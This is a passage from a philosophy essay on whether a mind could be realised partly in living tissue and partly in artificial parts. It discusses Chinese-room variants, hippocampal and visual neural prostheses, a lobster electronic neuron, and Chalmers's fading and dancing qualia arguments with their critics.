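Nasuto and Bishop also write that the mouse's brain "could be conditioned" to go through the patterns, which suggests that it could eventually do so without the light. The brain itself would then be running the program. But this mouse would no longer be much like Deisseroth's, which stopped turning as soon as the light went off. To answer any question about Chinese stories, the conditioned mouse's brain would need a vast new organisation, and the dispute is about whether a brain organised in that way would understand Chinese.

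Nasuto and colleagues give a better reply in the later paper. They argue that every computation needs a system that changes state by itself and constraints that channel those changes. A programmer chooses the constraints and interprets the result, so the meaning is the programmer's. In their view, training a culture simply imposes constraints on living tissue, and it does not matter whether the experimenter imposes them afresh each moment or builds them in by training.

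However, parents and teachers also choose many of the associations that a child learns. A child in Beijing learns to connect a sound with rice because other people already do, and nobody concludes that the meaning belongs only to her parents. Nasuto and colleagues could answer that she soon uses the word for her own purposes, such as getting rice. On their account, a constraint acquires meaning when it becomes useful to the system itself, and real cognitive agents also set constraints for themselves. This answer is sensible, but it makes the outside origin of the training much less important than whether the cell culture had any purposes for the training to serve.

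### Does something larger than the mouse understand?

A defender of the systems reply could say that the mouse understands nothing but that the mouse, the lights and the program together understand Chinese. Searle would answer by moving the whole system inside the mouse. That is impossible while a controller outside the mouse runs the program, so his answer applies only to the mouse whose brain has learned to run it by itself.

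Even when the man carries out the program in his head, critics reject Searle's assumption that a system inside him cannot understand anything he does not. Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of the brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one could not solve them. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll, who might know Chinese even though Hyde does not.

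The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes David Cole's argument for a separate mind, which is based on the room's answers. If someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answer would not be about Searle, and his memories and tastes would play no part in producing it. Similarly, the mouse's levers might spell out a fond description of dumplings, though the mouse has never tasted them. Any mind that understood the description would not be the mouse's, so the mouse's ignorance does not settle whether such a mind exists.

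Nasuto and colleagues answer a version of this objection from John Haugeland, who named the second personality in Searle's head Hao. They imagine Searle hearing a joke in Chinese. He follows the rules and responds correctly but does not find the joke funny, whereas he might laugh at it in English. They hold that such conscious experience is part of understanding, and that Searle lacks it when he acts as Hao.

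Haugeland's point was that Hao's states would not be Searle's, so he would expect Searle not to be amused even if Hao were. To show that Hao isn't amused either, Nasuto and colleagues would need a separate reason to think that running a program cannot produce feelings. The original Chinese room argument does not provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not directly support the conclusions about consciousness that Searle later drew from it.

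The systems reply may therefore protect functionalism from the driven mouse, but it does little to show that a mental state can be realised in living and artificial parts at once. If the controller works out the answers and the light moves the paws, any understanding depends on the controller. The mouse's brain is doing the job of a printer, and a printer could replace it without any loss of understanding, so the core realiser of the understanding would not include any living tissue. For the mouse to be an interesting hybrid, its neurons would have to help find the answer.

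### Does understanding need a metabolism?

The remaining argument is about needs. Nasuto and Bishop imagine someone asking Searle in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" He can learn from his rules how characters for outside things go together, but the rules do not connect any character with his own hunger. If his questioners locked the door and waited, he would starve without being able to ask for food in Chinese.

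The example shows that these rules are not connected to Searle's stomach, but it leaves open whether a program could be connected to the needs of the machine that runs it. A robot can measure the charge in its battery and, when the charge is low, stop what it is doing and look for a socket. Nasuto and Bishop would say that the battery reading is just another symbol, because a formal system has no physiological states and its apparent goals are its designer's.

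If "physiological" means that the needs must be those of living cells, this begs the question against functionalism by assuming that the material matters. Searle was more cautious. He thought that Martians made of different stuff might have intentionality, and called it an empirical question.

Nasuto and Bishop could rely instead on Cosmelli and Thompson's two requirements, which describe what a system must do without naming a material. A functionalist could add them to the description of the functional role. Tom Ziemke has similarly argued that a robot with several layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. The demand that a system have needs would then be a fair objection to today's animats and robots, but functionalism could accommodate it.

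Nasuto and Bishop argue for the stronger view on the grounds that a program is abstract and abstract rules can't make anything happen, whereas an animal's needs drive it to act. Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers have both answered arguments of this sort by saying that a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. Chalmers compares a program to a recipe, which is not itself crumbly but can be followed to make a crumbly cake.

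Nasuto and colleagues answer a similar point from Margaret Boden by saying that a processor merely obeys physical laws, and understands its instructions no more than a stream understands its way downhill. That is true, but a neuron obeys physical laws too. A more promising difference is that a living cell has to keep working to stay alive, while a transistor can sit idle for years. This difference between the parts of a hybrid is real, but it is much less clear why it should affect whether a symbol means "hamburger". A patient fed through a tube, on a schedule set by her nurses, can still follow a story about a restaurant, although understanding it does nothing to feed her. Cosmelli and Thompson could fairly reply that the rest of her body is still regulating itself.

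An experiment could at least separate the two versions of the demand. An engineer could let a culture's activity control its supply of nutrients, so that the culture had to act in certain ways to stay alive. If Nasuto and Bishop accepted that such a culture was on the way to having purposes, their demand would be about how a system is organised, and an artificial part could help meet it. If they did not, they would have to explain what else a body provides.

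## Artificial parts inside a living brain

A patient with electrodes in her brain plainly has a mind, so we don't need to ask whether the system has mental states, as we would with a dish of neurons. She already remembers and sees things, and the device takes over one of these jobs or helps with it. Nasuto and Bishop set such hybrids aside because the person could supply all the understanding. These hybrids are useful for studying mixed realisers, though, because there is certainly a memory or a percept to be realised. It is harder to tell whether the device realises some of it or only helps the brain to do so.

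### Copying one step in the hippocampus

The hippocampus lies deep in each side of the brain, and damage to it can leave a person unable to form new memories of events. Signals pass through it in stages, including one from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. Theodore Berger's group at the University of Southern California set out to build an electronic substitute for this stage. Most implants connect the brain to the outside world, as a cochlear implant does when it takes in sound. Song, Harway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* that a device like Berger's both receives signals from the brain and sends signals back to it. It therefore has to turn the firing of some neurons into firing that others can use.

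Berger and colleagues tested the idea on rats in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011). A rat pressed whichever of two levers appeared and, after a delay, had to press the other one to get a reward, so it had to remember which lever it had pressed first. Electrodes recorded neurons in CA3 and CA1 during the task, and their firing pattern differed between the two levers.

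The researchers did not try to copy the chemistry that connects the two regions. They fitted a statistical model to the recordings. For each CA1 neuron, the model has roughly this form:

w = u + a + ε, and the neuron fires when w ≥ θ

Here u is the combined effect of recent spikes in CA3, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, ε is random noise and θ is a threshold. The hardest part to model is u, because the effect of a spike fades with time, and two spikes close together may do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The model therefore has terms for pairs of spikes as well as single ones. To fit the model, researchers adjust these terms until the predicted CA1 spikes match the recorded ones as closely as possible. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, the developers later removed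 most of the terms, which cut the number of adjustable values about tenfold without making the predictions less accurate.

The team then infused the hippocampus with a drug that disrupted signalling between its neurons. The rats still knew the rule, but Berger said that they could remember for only five to ten seconds which lever they had pressed. When a computer stimulated CA1 with patterns derived from the model, the drugged rats did much better after long delays. Similar stimulation also improved the performance of undrugged rats.

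Nasuto and Bishop overstate the result when they write that the implant replaced the hippocampus's input/output function. The drug disrupted the region but did not remove it, and the pulses worked by making living CA1 neurons fire. The device replaced a connection between two groups of cells, in a task that only required remembering left or right.

Nasuto and Bishop also mention an implant for the cerebellum, which helps animals learn well-timed movements. If a puff of air to the eye regularly follows a tone, a rat learns to blink at the tone alone. Rats with an inactivated cerebellum could not learn such responses, but they could when an implant imitated the cerebellum's inputs and outputs. Because the tissue that normally stores the association was inactive, the change that linked the tone to the blink was presumably in the implant.

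### From rats to patients

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), by Hampson, Song and colleagues, reports the first human test of the hippocampal device. The eight participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had already put electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes two tasks. In one, patients saw an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five. Stimulation based on their own neural firing patterns raised their performance by 37% over baseline. In the other, they identified photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35%. These are relative gains, so a patient who would have identified 60 of 100 photographs without the device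 would identify about 81 with it.

Random pulses left performance the same or made it worse, so electrical stimulation alone did not explain the gain. Robert Hampson said the stimulation boosted the patients' own memory rather than replacing it.

Later results are less impressive. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports on 25 patients from the same pool. Some received stimulation patterns that the model calculated from their CA3 activity as they looked at each picture. Others received a fixed pattern for the picture's category, such as "animal", and a few tried both methods. The table gives the percentage of pictures that patients later recognised, with both methods combined.

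| History of head injury | Patients | Intended pattern | No stimulation | Random or wrong-category pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 81.1 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Repeated, mild to moderate | 7 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Serious | 7 | 80.5 | 70.6 | 60.2 |

Roeder and colleagues conclude that stimulation helped patients with head injuries more than the others, but in these combined scores every group gained about ten percentage points. They also left the buildings category out of the results for fixed patterns because stimulation for that category had consistently worsened performance, so the true average benefit was probably smaller than reported.

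The fixed patterns matter for the philosophical question because they might show that a device can supply a particular content. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues showed 14 patients pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they used a model to find firing that went with one category and not the others, and turned it into a four-second pattern of pulses. They had enough trials to test 67 combinations of patient and category. Recognition improved significantly in nine of them and got worse in five. When the pattern belonged to the wrong category, recognition improved in seven and got worse in nine.

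That is weak evidence that the patterns carried content. A typical combination had only six or seven trials with the right pattern, which gave the study about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. The clearest sign came from six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Their improvements outnumbered declines by nine to two with the right pattern, while improvements and declines were equally common with the wrong one. The researchers say the patterns were less specific to their categories than they had intended.

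Michael Kahana of the University of Pennsylvania has developed a different kind of memory implant, which delivers a short burst of stimulation when its software detects signs that the brain is in a poor state to store new information. It is not designed to supply the pattern for any memory. Nia Therapeutics, the company Kahana co-founded, says that in earlier experiments with external equipment such bursts improved delayed recall by about 20%, while bursts at random times had no benefit. Penn Today's *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration gave the implant its "Breakthrough Device" designation in March 2026. The designation is not an approval for sale. The published test of the fully implanted version used three sheep.

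### An electronic neuron in a lobster

The smallest artificial part of this kind replaced a few cells. In the California spiny lobster, a circuit of 14 neurons produces the rhythm that moves food out of the stomach. Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues had already connected living neurons to simulated ones (*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*). A San Diego group that included Attila Szücs and Allen Selverston then built a physical electronic neuron (*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, Szücs, Varona and colleagues, 2000). Its parts cost $7.50, according to a 1999 UCSD press release.

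A detailed description of one of these cells would need hundreds of variables, but the group had found that three were enough to reproduce its overall behaviour. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give a later version with four. Two of its equations show how it produces bursts of spikes:

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

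The variable x is the voltage across the cell's membrane, y is a fast current and z is a slow one. I is a steady input, and the other letters are constants. Because μ is only about 0.002, z changes slowly. It builds up while the voltage is high and then lowers the voltage, which ends the burst. After that, z falls and another burst can begin. The remaining equations describe y and an even slower process that represents the movement of calcium inside the cell.

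The equipment imitates a direct electrical connection between two cells by measuring the difference between their voltages. It then sends a proportional current into one cell and the opposite current into the other, so that each continuously affects the other. The experimenters could also adjust the shape of the electronic signal to suit the particular living cell it was connected to.

The normal rhythm broke down when the San Diego group removed key neurons, and returned when they connected the electronic neuron to the remaining cells. According to Szücs and colleagues, the rhythm returned whether the electronic neuron's own firing was regular or irregular, so the electronic neuron was not simply supplying a regular beat for the other cells to follow.

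"Replacing" a neuron therefore meant taking over its electrical contribution to one rhythm. The circuit had none of the cell's chemistry, so it could not respond to the hormones that adjust this rhythm in a living lobster, and it could not grow or repair itself. Whether it was a good replacement depends on whether we count only the cell's role in the rhythm, which the circuit filled, or everything the cell does for the animal. The group planned to replace the other neurons one by one, as philosophers imagine happening to a whole human brain.

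### Flashes in the visual cortex

An electrical pulse from an implant in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can make a blind person see a phosphene, a small spot or flash of light. This experience is certainly mental. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues in Spain reported on a woman who had been blind for 16 years and had an array of 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. By stimulating through several electrodes at once, they enabled her to recognise some letters. Experiments with monkeys have used more electrodes, about a thousand, to produce recognisable shapes.

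The evidence for these percepts is patients' reports. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, describe the human results so far as simple percepts, and note that someone who thinks consciousness requires living material could always doubt the reports. That doubt is more serious for an implant that replaces a large part of the brain. In the woman's case, the living visual cortex is still present and active, and there is little reason to think she was mistaken about seeing light.

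The choice of electrode affects where the phosphene appears, so the implant helps to determine the content of the experience. But a finger pressed against the side of a closed eye can also produce a phosphene, whose position depends on where the finger presses, and nobody thinks the finger is part of the experience. Like most interfaces, the visual implant relies on the brain to interpret its signals. Brent Roeder contrasted this with the hippocampal project in Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, saying that his team was trying to match what the brain was already doing.

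### Component, tool or trigger

Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a way to decide such cases in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Under their parity principle, something in the world is part of a cognitive process if we would readily call it that if it did the same job in the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, where another person would remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, and that the belief was partly in the notebook. They require, among other conditions, that the notebook be reliably available and that Otto trust it automatically.

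The principle was meant to stop people from assuming that the mind ends at the skull. An implant is already inside the skull, so the remaining prejudice would be about its material. To set that aside, we can ask whether we would count the device as part of the process if it were made of neurons. It seems we would count Berger's device, at least while the rat is storing the memory, because it does some of the work that the connection from CA3 to CA1 does when a healthy hippocampus forms memories.

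Parity gives less support for counting Kahana's device as part of a memory. Suppose a cluster of neurons detected that the cortex was sluggish and stimulated it. Neurons in the brainstem do something similar when they keep a person alert. Nobody could learn a list of words without them, but few people would say they are part of the memory of a word on the list. A device can therefore have the same status as living tissue without being part of any particular mental state.

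In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark gives even less weight to whether a part is inside the body. He argues that human brains are unusually ready to make tools part of how they solve problems, and that people were cyborgs in this sense long before anyone had an implant. He cares about how closely a tool and its user work together. A good tool becomes "transparent", meaning the user stops noticing it and attends only to the task, as a skilled writer does with a pen.

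This is a plausible account of how people use tools, but transparency is a poor test for mixed realisers. A heart pacemaker is about as transparent as a device can be, and it realises none of its owner's beliefs. Clark could reply that a pacemaker plays no part in solving problems. But then the test depends mainly on what the device does with information, and the user's failure to notice it adds little.

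Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that arguments like Clark's confuse causing a mental process with being part of it. They joke that if someone asked why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that the question is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that does.

Both points seem right, and together they mean that an implant's connection to a brain does not by itself settle whether the implant is a component of the cognitive system. Adams and Aizawa do not rule implants out, however. They hold that cognition happens to take place in brains, as far as we know, but could in principle take place elsewhere. They ask for a reason to count a device as a component beyond its effects on the brain.

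Carl Craver suggested one such reason in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Roughly, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the mechanism does, and making the mechanism do it also changes the part. The test is imperfect, since it may count things that merely supply input, such as the eyes, as parts. But it separates the two methods of stimulating the hippocampus quite well. If a patient daydreamed while a picture of a horse was on the screen, her CA3 neurons would presumably fire differently, so a device that worked from them would send different pulses to CA1. With the fixed patterns, a script specified in advance which picture would appear and selected the "animal" pattern, so the patient would have received the same pulses whatever she was thinking. The content then came from the experimenters, and the device was more like someone whispering "animal" to her than like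 a part of her memory.

The visual implant also does badly on this test. If the woman had imagined a flash, nothing in the electrodes would have changed. The pulses caused her to see light, but the activity that followed in her own cortex most likely realised the experience. An implant that took over a middle stage of vision, receiving signals from some visual neurons and passing them on to others, would be a much stronger candidate for being part of what realises an experience.

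The electronic neuron easily passes this test. Changing it alters the rhythm, and changes in the living cells alter its voltage. The restored rhythm therefore has a mixed core realiser, as in the second version of the counting machine, where the count depended on both the neurons and the circuit. This doesn't show that a mental state can have a mixed core realiser, because a stomach rhythm isn't a mental state.

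Even for the hippocampal device that works from live CA3 activity, the test suggests only that the process of storing a memory can be partly artificial. A stored memory is a state that lasts after that process has ended. In the human trials, the researchers stimulated patients only while they were first looking at the pictures. When patients recognised a picture up to 75 minutes later, the device was not stimulating them, and whatever let them recognise it was in their own brains. The device may therefore have shaped a memory that was realised wholly in living tissue.

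The cerebellar implant is different because the rat still needs it after learning. If an experimenter disconnected the implant, the rat should stop blinking at the tone. The lasting change is in the device, so the device is probably the core realiser of the learned response, while the total realiser also includes the nerves that carry the tone and close the eyelid. This is the best example here of learning stored in an artificial part of a living animal, but the memory is very modest. A tendency to blink is much simpler than a belief that a puff of air is coming, and the learning does not seem to require any experience, since Roni Hogri and colleagues reported similar results in anaesthetised rats in 2015.

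Improved test scores alone cannot show that a memory is partly realised in a device. Coffee, for example, may help a person remember what she read without storing any of it. In the human trials, patients rated how familiar each picture looked, and the device could have raised their scores just by making them encode the pictures more attentively. Random pulses did not have the same effect, which makes a completely general effect unlikely but does not show where the memory is.

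*Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* (Song, 2026) describes an even clearer example of the difference between producing a memory and realising it. When doctors stimulated an area near a man's hypothalamus to treat his obesity, he unexpectedly had vivid memories from his own life. The electrodes held no information about his past, so they can only have triggered memories that his brain already held. Song, who helped to develop the hippocampal prosthesis, considers it an open question whether writing a detailed pattern into the hippocampus could produce a genuine experience of remembering.

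The case for a mixed memory would be much stronger if a patient had a permanent prosthesis that also worked during recall. Suppose she was describing her sister's wedding, and when the device was switched off she could no longer recall the guests' faces but could still recall the music. Suppose too that the device's activity changed whenever she turned to a different event. The device would then be doing the job of part of a healthy hippocampus while she was remembering.

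## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Since at least 1980, philosophers have imagined replacing every neuron in a human brain. That year, Zenon Pylyshyn described someone whose brain cells are replaced by chips a few at a time and who keeps talking as before. The person certainly has experiences at the start. Halfway through, any experience that remains might depend on neurons and chips together, which was not true of the flashes of light from the visual implant.

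David Chalmers developed the case in detail to answer an objection to functionalism that Ned Block had made famous.

### A nation that imitates a brain

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs light lamps inside it, and buttons send signals to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. Inside the head is a crowd of tiny men, each of whom carries out one entry in the machine table that describes you. For example, one man waits until the card reads G and lamp 17 is lit, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

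Block next replaces the tiny men with a billion people in China, who communicate by two-way radio. Letters displayed on satellites replace the card. For an hour, the nation controls the body just as your brain would. A functionalist who defines mental states by the machine table would say that the whole system then has your mental states, including any pain. Block doubts that it feels anything. His "absent qualia" objection is that a system could have all the right functional states and no experience.

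Block rejects the objection that a billion people with radios would be too slow. He argues that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could talk to them only by using time-lapse photography, and that their speed would be no reason to deny them minds. Each of us knows that a brain can have experiences, because we have both, and nobody knows this about a nation. This answers the objection that grey brain tissue doesn't look capable of experience either. Block adds that the system winces because someone designed it to imitate your winces, so its wincing is poor evidence of pain.

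Block concludes that functionalists must give an independent reason to believe their theory. Chalmers tried to give one that does not depend on how strange the nation seems.

### The fading argument

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, in corresponding states, has exactly the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. It must be specified in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers mostly takes the components to be single neurons. A brain has about 100 billion of these, so Block's billion citizens would be too few to replace them one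 for one.

His first argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. Between the person and Robot there is a series of systems, each with slightly more silicon than the last and all with the same organisation.
3. Along this series, experience must either stop at a single step or fade gradually.
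4. It is very unlikely to stop at a single step.
5. It is very unlikely to fade.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is very probably false.

In the series, each chip does what the neuron it replaces would have done. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's digital output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals directly, so converters are needed only where a chip connects to living tissue.

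Step 4 rests on the point that, if experience stopped suddenly, an experimenter could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks no known law of nature has a break like that. Some physical systems do change dramatically after a tiny push, but they pass through intermediate states, so they are examples of fast fading.

Step 5 is about a system halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, because he has the original person's organisation. But if experience fades along the series, he may be seeing a tepid pink and hearing a distant rumble. If a judgement is a functional state, Joe does judge that the red is bright, so he isn't lying. He would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, despite being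 rational, attentive and conscious.

Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because rational people who pay attention can generally judge their own experience correctly. Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, but they also stop functioning like someone who is wide awake. Some people who have gone blind after brain damage insist they can see (Anton syndrome). Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. He concludes that Joe's experience is just as vivid as the original person's, and that Robot is conscious too.

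### The dancing argument

This leaves open whether the chips might change one kind of experience into another. If red gradually became blue along the series, Joe would still see as many shades as he thought he did, and would not be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility:

1. Suppose that a living person and a silicon system have the same organisation, but the person sees red where the silicon system sees blue.
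2. Replace the person's brain a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue, so at some stage replacing one more tenth must make a noticeable difference.
3. At that stage, leave the neurons in place, install the silicon circuit beside them as a backup, and add a switch between the two.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth then makes the person's experience "dance" between two noticeably different colours.
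5. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the person does not notice any change.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying attention would miss such a change.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is very probably false.

The person with the switch is already a hybrid, unless the noticeable difference comes with the first tenth of the brain replaced. Chalmers keeps the replaced part small because switching half a brain at once might create a new person, who could not be expected to notice a change. The argument does not rule out very slight differences, such as between neighbouring shades of dark red, or differences at the edge of vision that nobody attends to.

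Chalmers originally thought this the more powerful of the two arguments, but he now prefers the first, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). The second has a weakness that the first avoids. To notice a change, a person has to compare the present colour with a memory of the earlier one. If the switch also affected how the remembered colour seemed, the two would match, and failing to notice the difference would be less strange.

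### What would follow

Chalmers's arguments concern natural possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow. A stone that floats upwards when dropped is logically possible but not naturally possible, and he thinks the same is true of Robot without experience. He doesn't claim to have shown that a silicon system without experience is logically impossible. He accepts that fading and dancing experiences are conceivable, and his arguments start from the observed fact that certain brains are conscious, which logic alone doesn't guarantee.

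Someone could therefore accept both arguments and still deny that pain simply is a functional state. The laws of nature might instead ensure that pain always accompanies a certain organisation. Chalmers calls his position "nonreductive functionalism" and says it is compatible with the view that experience is something beyond the physical world.

Natural possibility is enough for a hybrid mind. If organisational invariance is true and the chips are possible, every system in the series, including Joe, has the same experiences as the original person. Suppose the core realiser of seeing red is activity in some patch of visual cortex. If the patch contains more than one neuron, gradual replacement will at some point leave it partly living and partly silicon, so a single experience of red will have a mixed core realiser.

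The conclusion depends on both conditions, though. Critics have challenged the principle by offering other accounts of what Joe experiences, and have argued that silicon chips could not do a neuron's job.

### What Joe might be experiencing

John Searle suggested in 1992 that such a patient might know that something had gone wrong. As the chips spread, her vision shrinks, and she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice calmly report a red object. On this account, she is right about her experience but has lost control of what she says.

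Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could be her horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips. This is a good reply, because unless a person's beliefs can change without any change in her brain's organisation, she has no new thoughts.

Block instead accepts that Joe could be badly wrong. As Mogensen reports, Block denies that Joe is free of malfunction, because if Joe's experience has faded, then whatever normally gives people knowledge of their experience is failing in him. Chalmers answers that Joe must be working properly because his organisation is normal, but this assumes that proper working depends only on organisation, which is close to what Chalmers set out to prove.

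The evidence that rational people judge their experience correctly also comes entirely from people without chips in their brains. Anyone who thinks Robot's reports are worthless already believes that chips can produce a convincing report of bright red without any experience of red, and so needs some reason to trust Joe's reports, which chips also help to produce. Chalmers can say that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious and so has some experience to judge. That makes Joe's error more surprising, but it is hard to say how much more, because nobody has observed anyone like him.

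Imagining Joe's experience as pink may also be misleading, because pink is a different colour from red, not a smaller amount of experience. It isn't clear what seeing bright red "less" would be like.

Mogensen proposes that Joe never has a faded experience. He compares the series to gradually replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but a bronze of anyone else never stands there. Suppose that the experience of watching the game is a certain overall pattern of brain activity. The chips preserve the pattern, but it becomes less and less clear that the activity counts as brain activity. In the middle of the series, it is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other.

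If this is right, experience neither stops at a definite step nor gradually dims. No system in the series is both definitely conscious and badly wrong about its experience, so the series contains no exception to the regularity that Chalmers relies on.

Mogensen also assumes that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a larger conscious whole. Without this assumption, if the surgeons replaced all the neurons that handle vision first, one would expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his hearing. He would then be blind without knowing it, which is the kind of error Mogensen wants to avoid. With the assumption, it is indeterminate whether Joe sees or hears anything as long as it is indeterminate whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity.

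Some biological theorists reject this assumption because they think activity in the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself, even if it never reaches the processes a person uses to report what she sees. They therefore already have a reason to doubt the fading argument's premise that people always know what they are experiencing.

Mogensen shows that a biological theorist can consistently resist the argument, but his comparison with the statue fits pain less well. Once we know how much bronze and gold the statue contains, nothing important depends on whether we call it a bronze. But if Joe has a headache, on this view it is indeterminate whether he is in severe pain or feels nothing, which seems a much more important question to leave unsettled. Mogensen could fairly answer that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, so there may have been animals for which this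 was also indeterminate. If he is right, it may also be indeterminate whether a half-replaced brain has any experience for its mixed parts to realise.

### What a neuron does besides firing

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anyone could make the chips. The thought experiment treats a neuron as a device that receives signals and either fires or doesn't, but neurons do much more than that.

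Neurons send some of their signals as chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. Nitric oxide, a gas, can affect neurons that share no synapse with the cell that released it. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also serves as a signal between them, so an artificial part that ran on electricity might still have to detect and release it. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes, which biologists once regarded mainly as support for neurons, help to regulate synapses. In fruit flies, they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. A single branch of a neuron can also send signals locally without the whole cell firing, so it is unclear whether the neuron is the right unit to replace.

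A neuron also changes itself as it works, so its "output" has to include any change in how it tends to respond next time. In principle a chip could calculate all this, but it would have to do so quickly enough and in a very small space. Cao points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a thousandth of a second already takes a huge amount of computing.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind on the subject, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate does not really make sense. His simplest example, in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), is timing. If one process in the duplicate takes a millisecond longer, the duplicate does something slightly different. Functional similarity comes in degrees, so it would be odd to ask how large a difference a "perfect" duplicate may have. As chips replace neurons, small differences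 will add up, both inside the brain and in behaviour, so we need not conclude that experience stays the same.

A neuron and its artificial replacement may differ in more than timing. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith describes the inside of a cell as a storm in which water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, and it must keep itself alive at the same time. Engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible through use. A living cell's processing is tied to its upkeep, and Godfrey-Smith thinks a silicon part could match it only coarsely.

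He also gives a role to electrical rhythms across large groups of cells, which electrodes on the scalp can detect as brain waves. These rhythms depend partly on movements of charge too weak to make a neuron fire. An experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues suggests that they matter. The researchers showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. The flies normally attended to the larger one, and their brain activity followed its flicker. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that the flies associated the smaller object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a faster rhythm of their own brains synchronised with its flicker. A chip that passed on spikes correctly but did not contribute to such rhythms might disturb attention.

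This is evidence about attention, not directly about experience. Block has asked Godfrey-Smith why the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on consciousness if such rhythms matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

Chalmers replies to the point about timing that neurons are noisy, and the same neuron in the same situation might have fired slightly earlier or later. An artificial part therefore only needs to stay within the real neuron's range of variation. If it does, the brain behaves in a way it might have behaved anyway. Godfrey-Smith answers that this reply considers one operation at a time. Neurons change as they work, so over months a living brain and its imitation would diverge.

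That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the fading argument, which doesn't require Joe to match the original person to the millisecond. If the chips are good enough that he still judges the uniforms to be bright red, we can ask how he could be so wrong about his experience. Godfrey-Smith would have to show that the accumulated differences change the experience itself. He says he has not shown this, and claims only to have removed a reason for thinking that they couldn't.

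None of this refutes organisational invariance either. The principle concerns systems with the same organisation, so it doesn't apply to silicon if silicon can't have a brain's organisation. Chalmers makes this point himself, and Cao accepts that her argument is compatible with the principle. But if no part unlike a neuron could ever take a neuron's place, we could learn nothing about hybrids from the principle.

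### Which details have to survive

A replacement for a neuron need not copy all of its properties, such as its colour and weight. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that what counts as a duplicate depends on the phenomenon in question and on a scientific model of it. For example, a total artificial heart counts as a duplicate of a heart because it shares the causal powers that matter for pumping blood, although it has none of a heart's cells.

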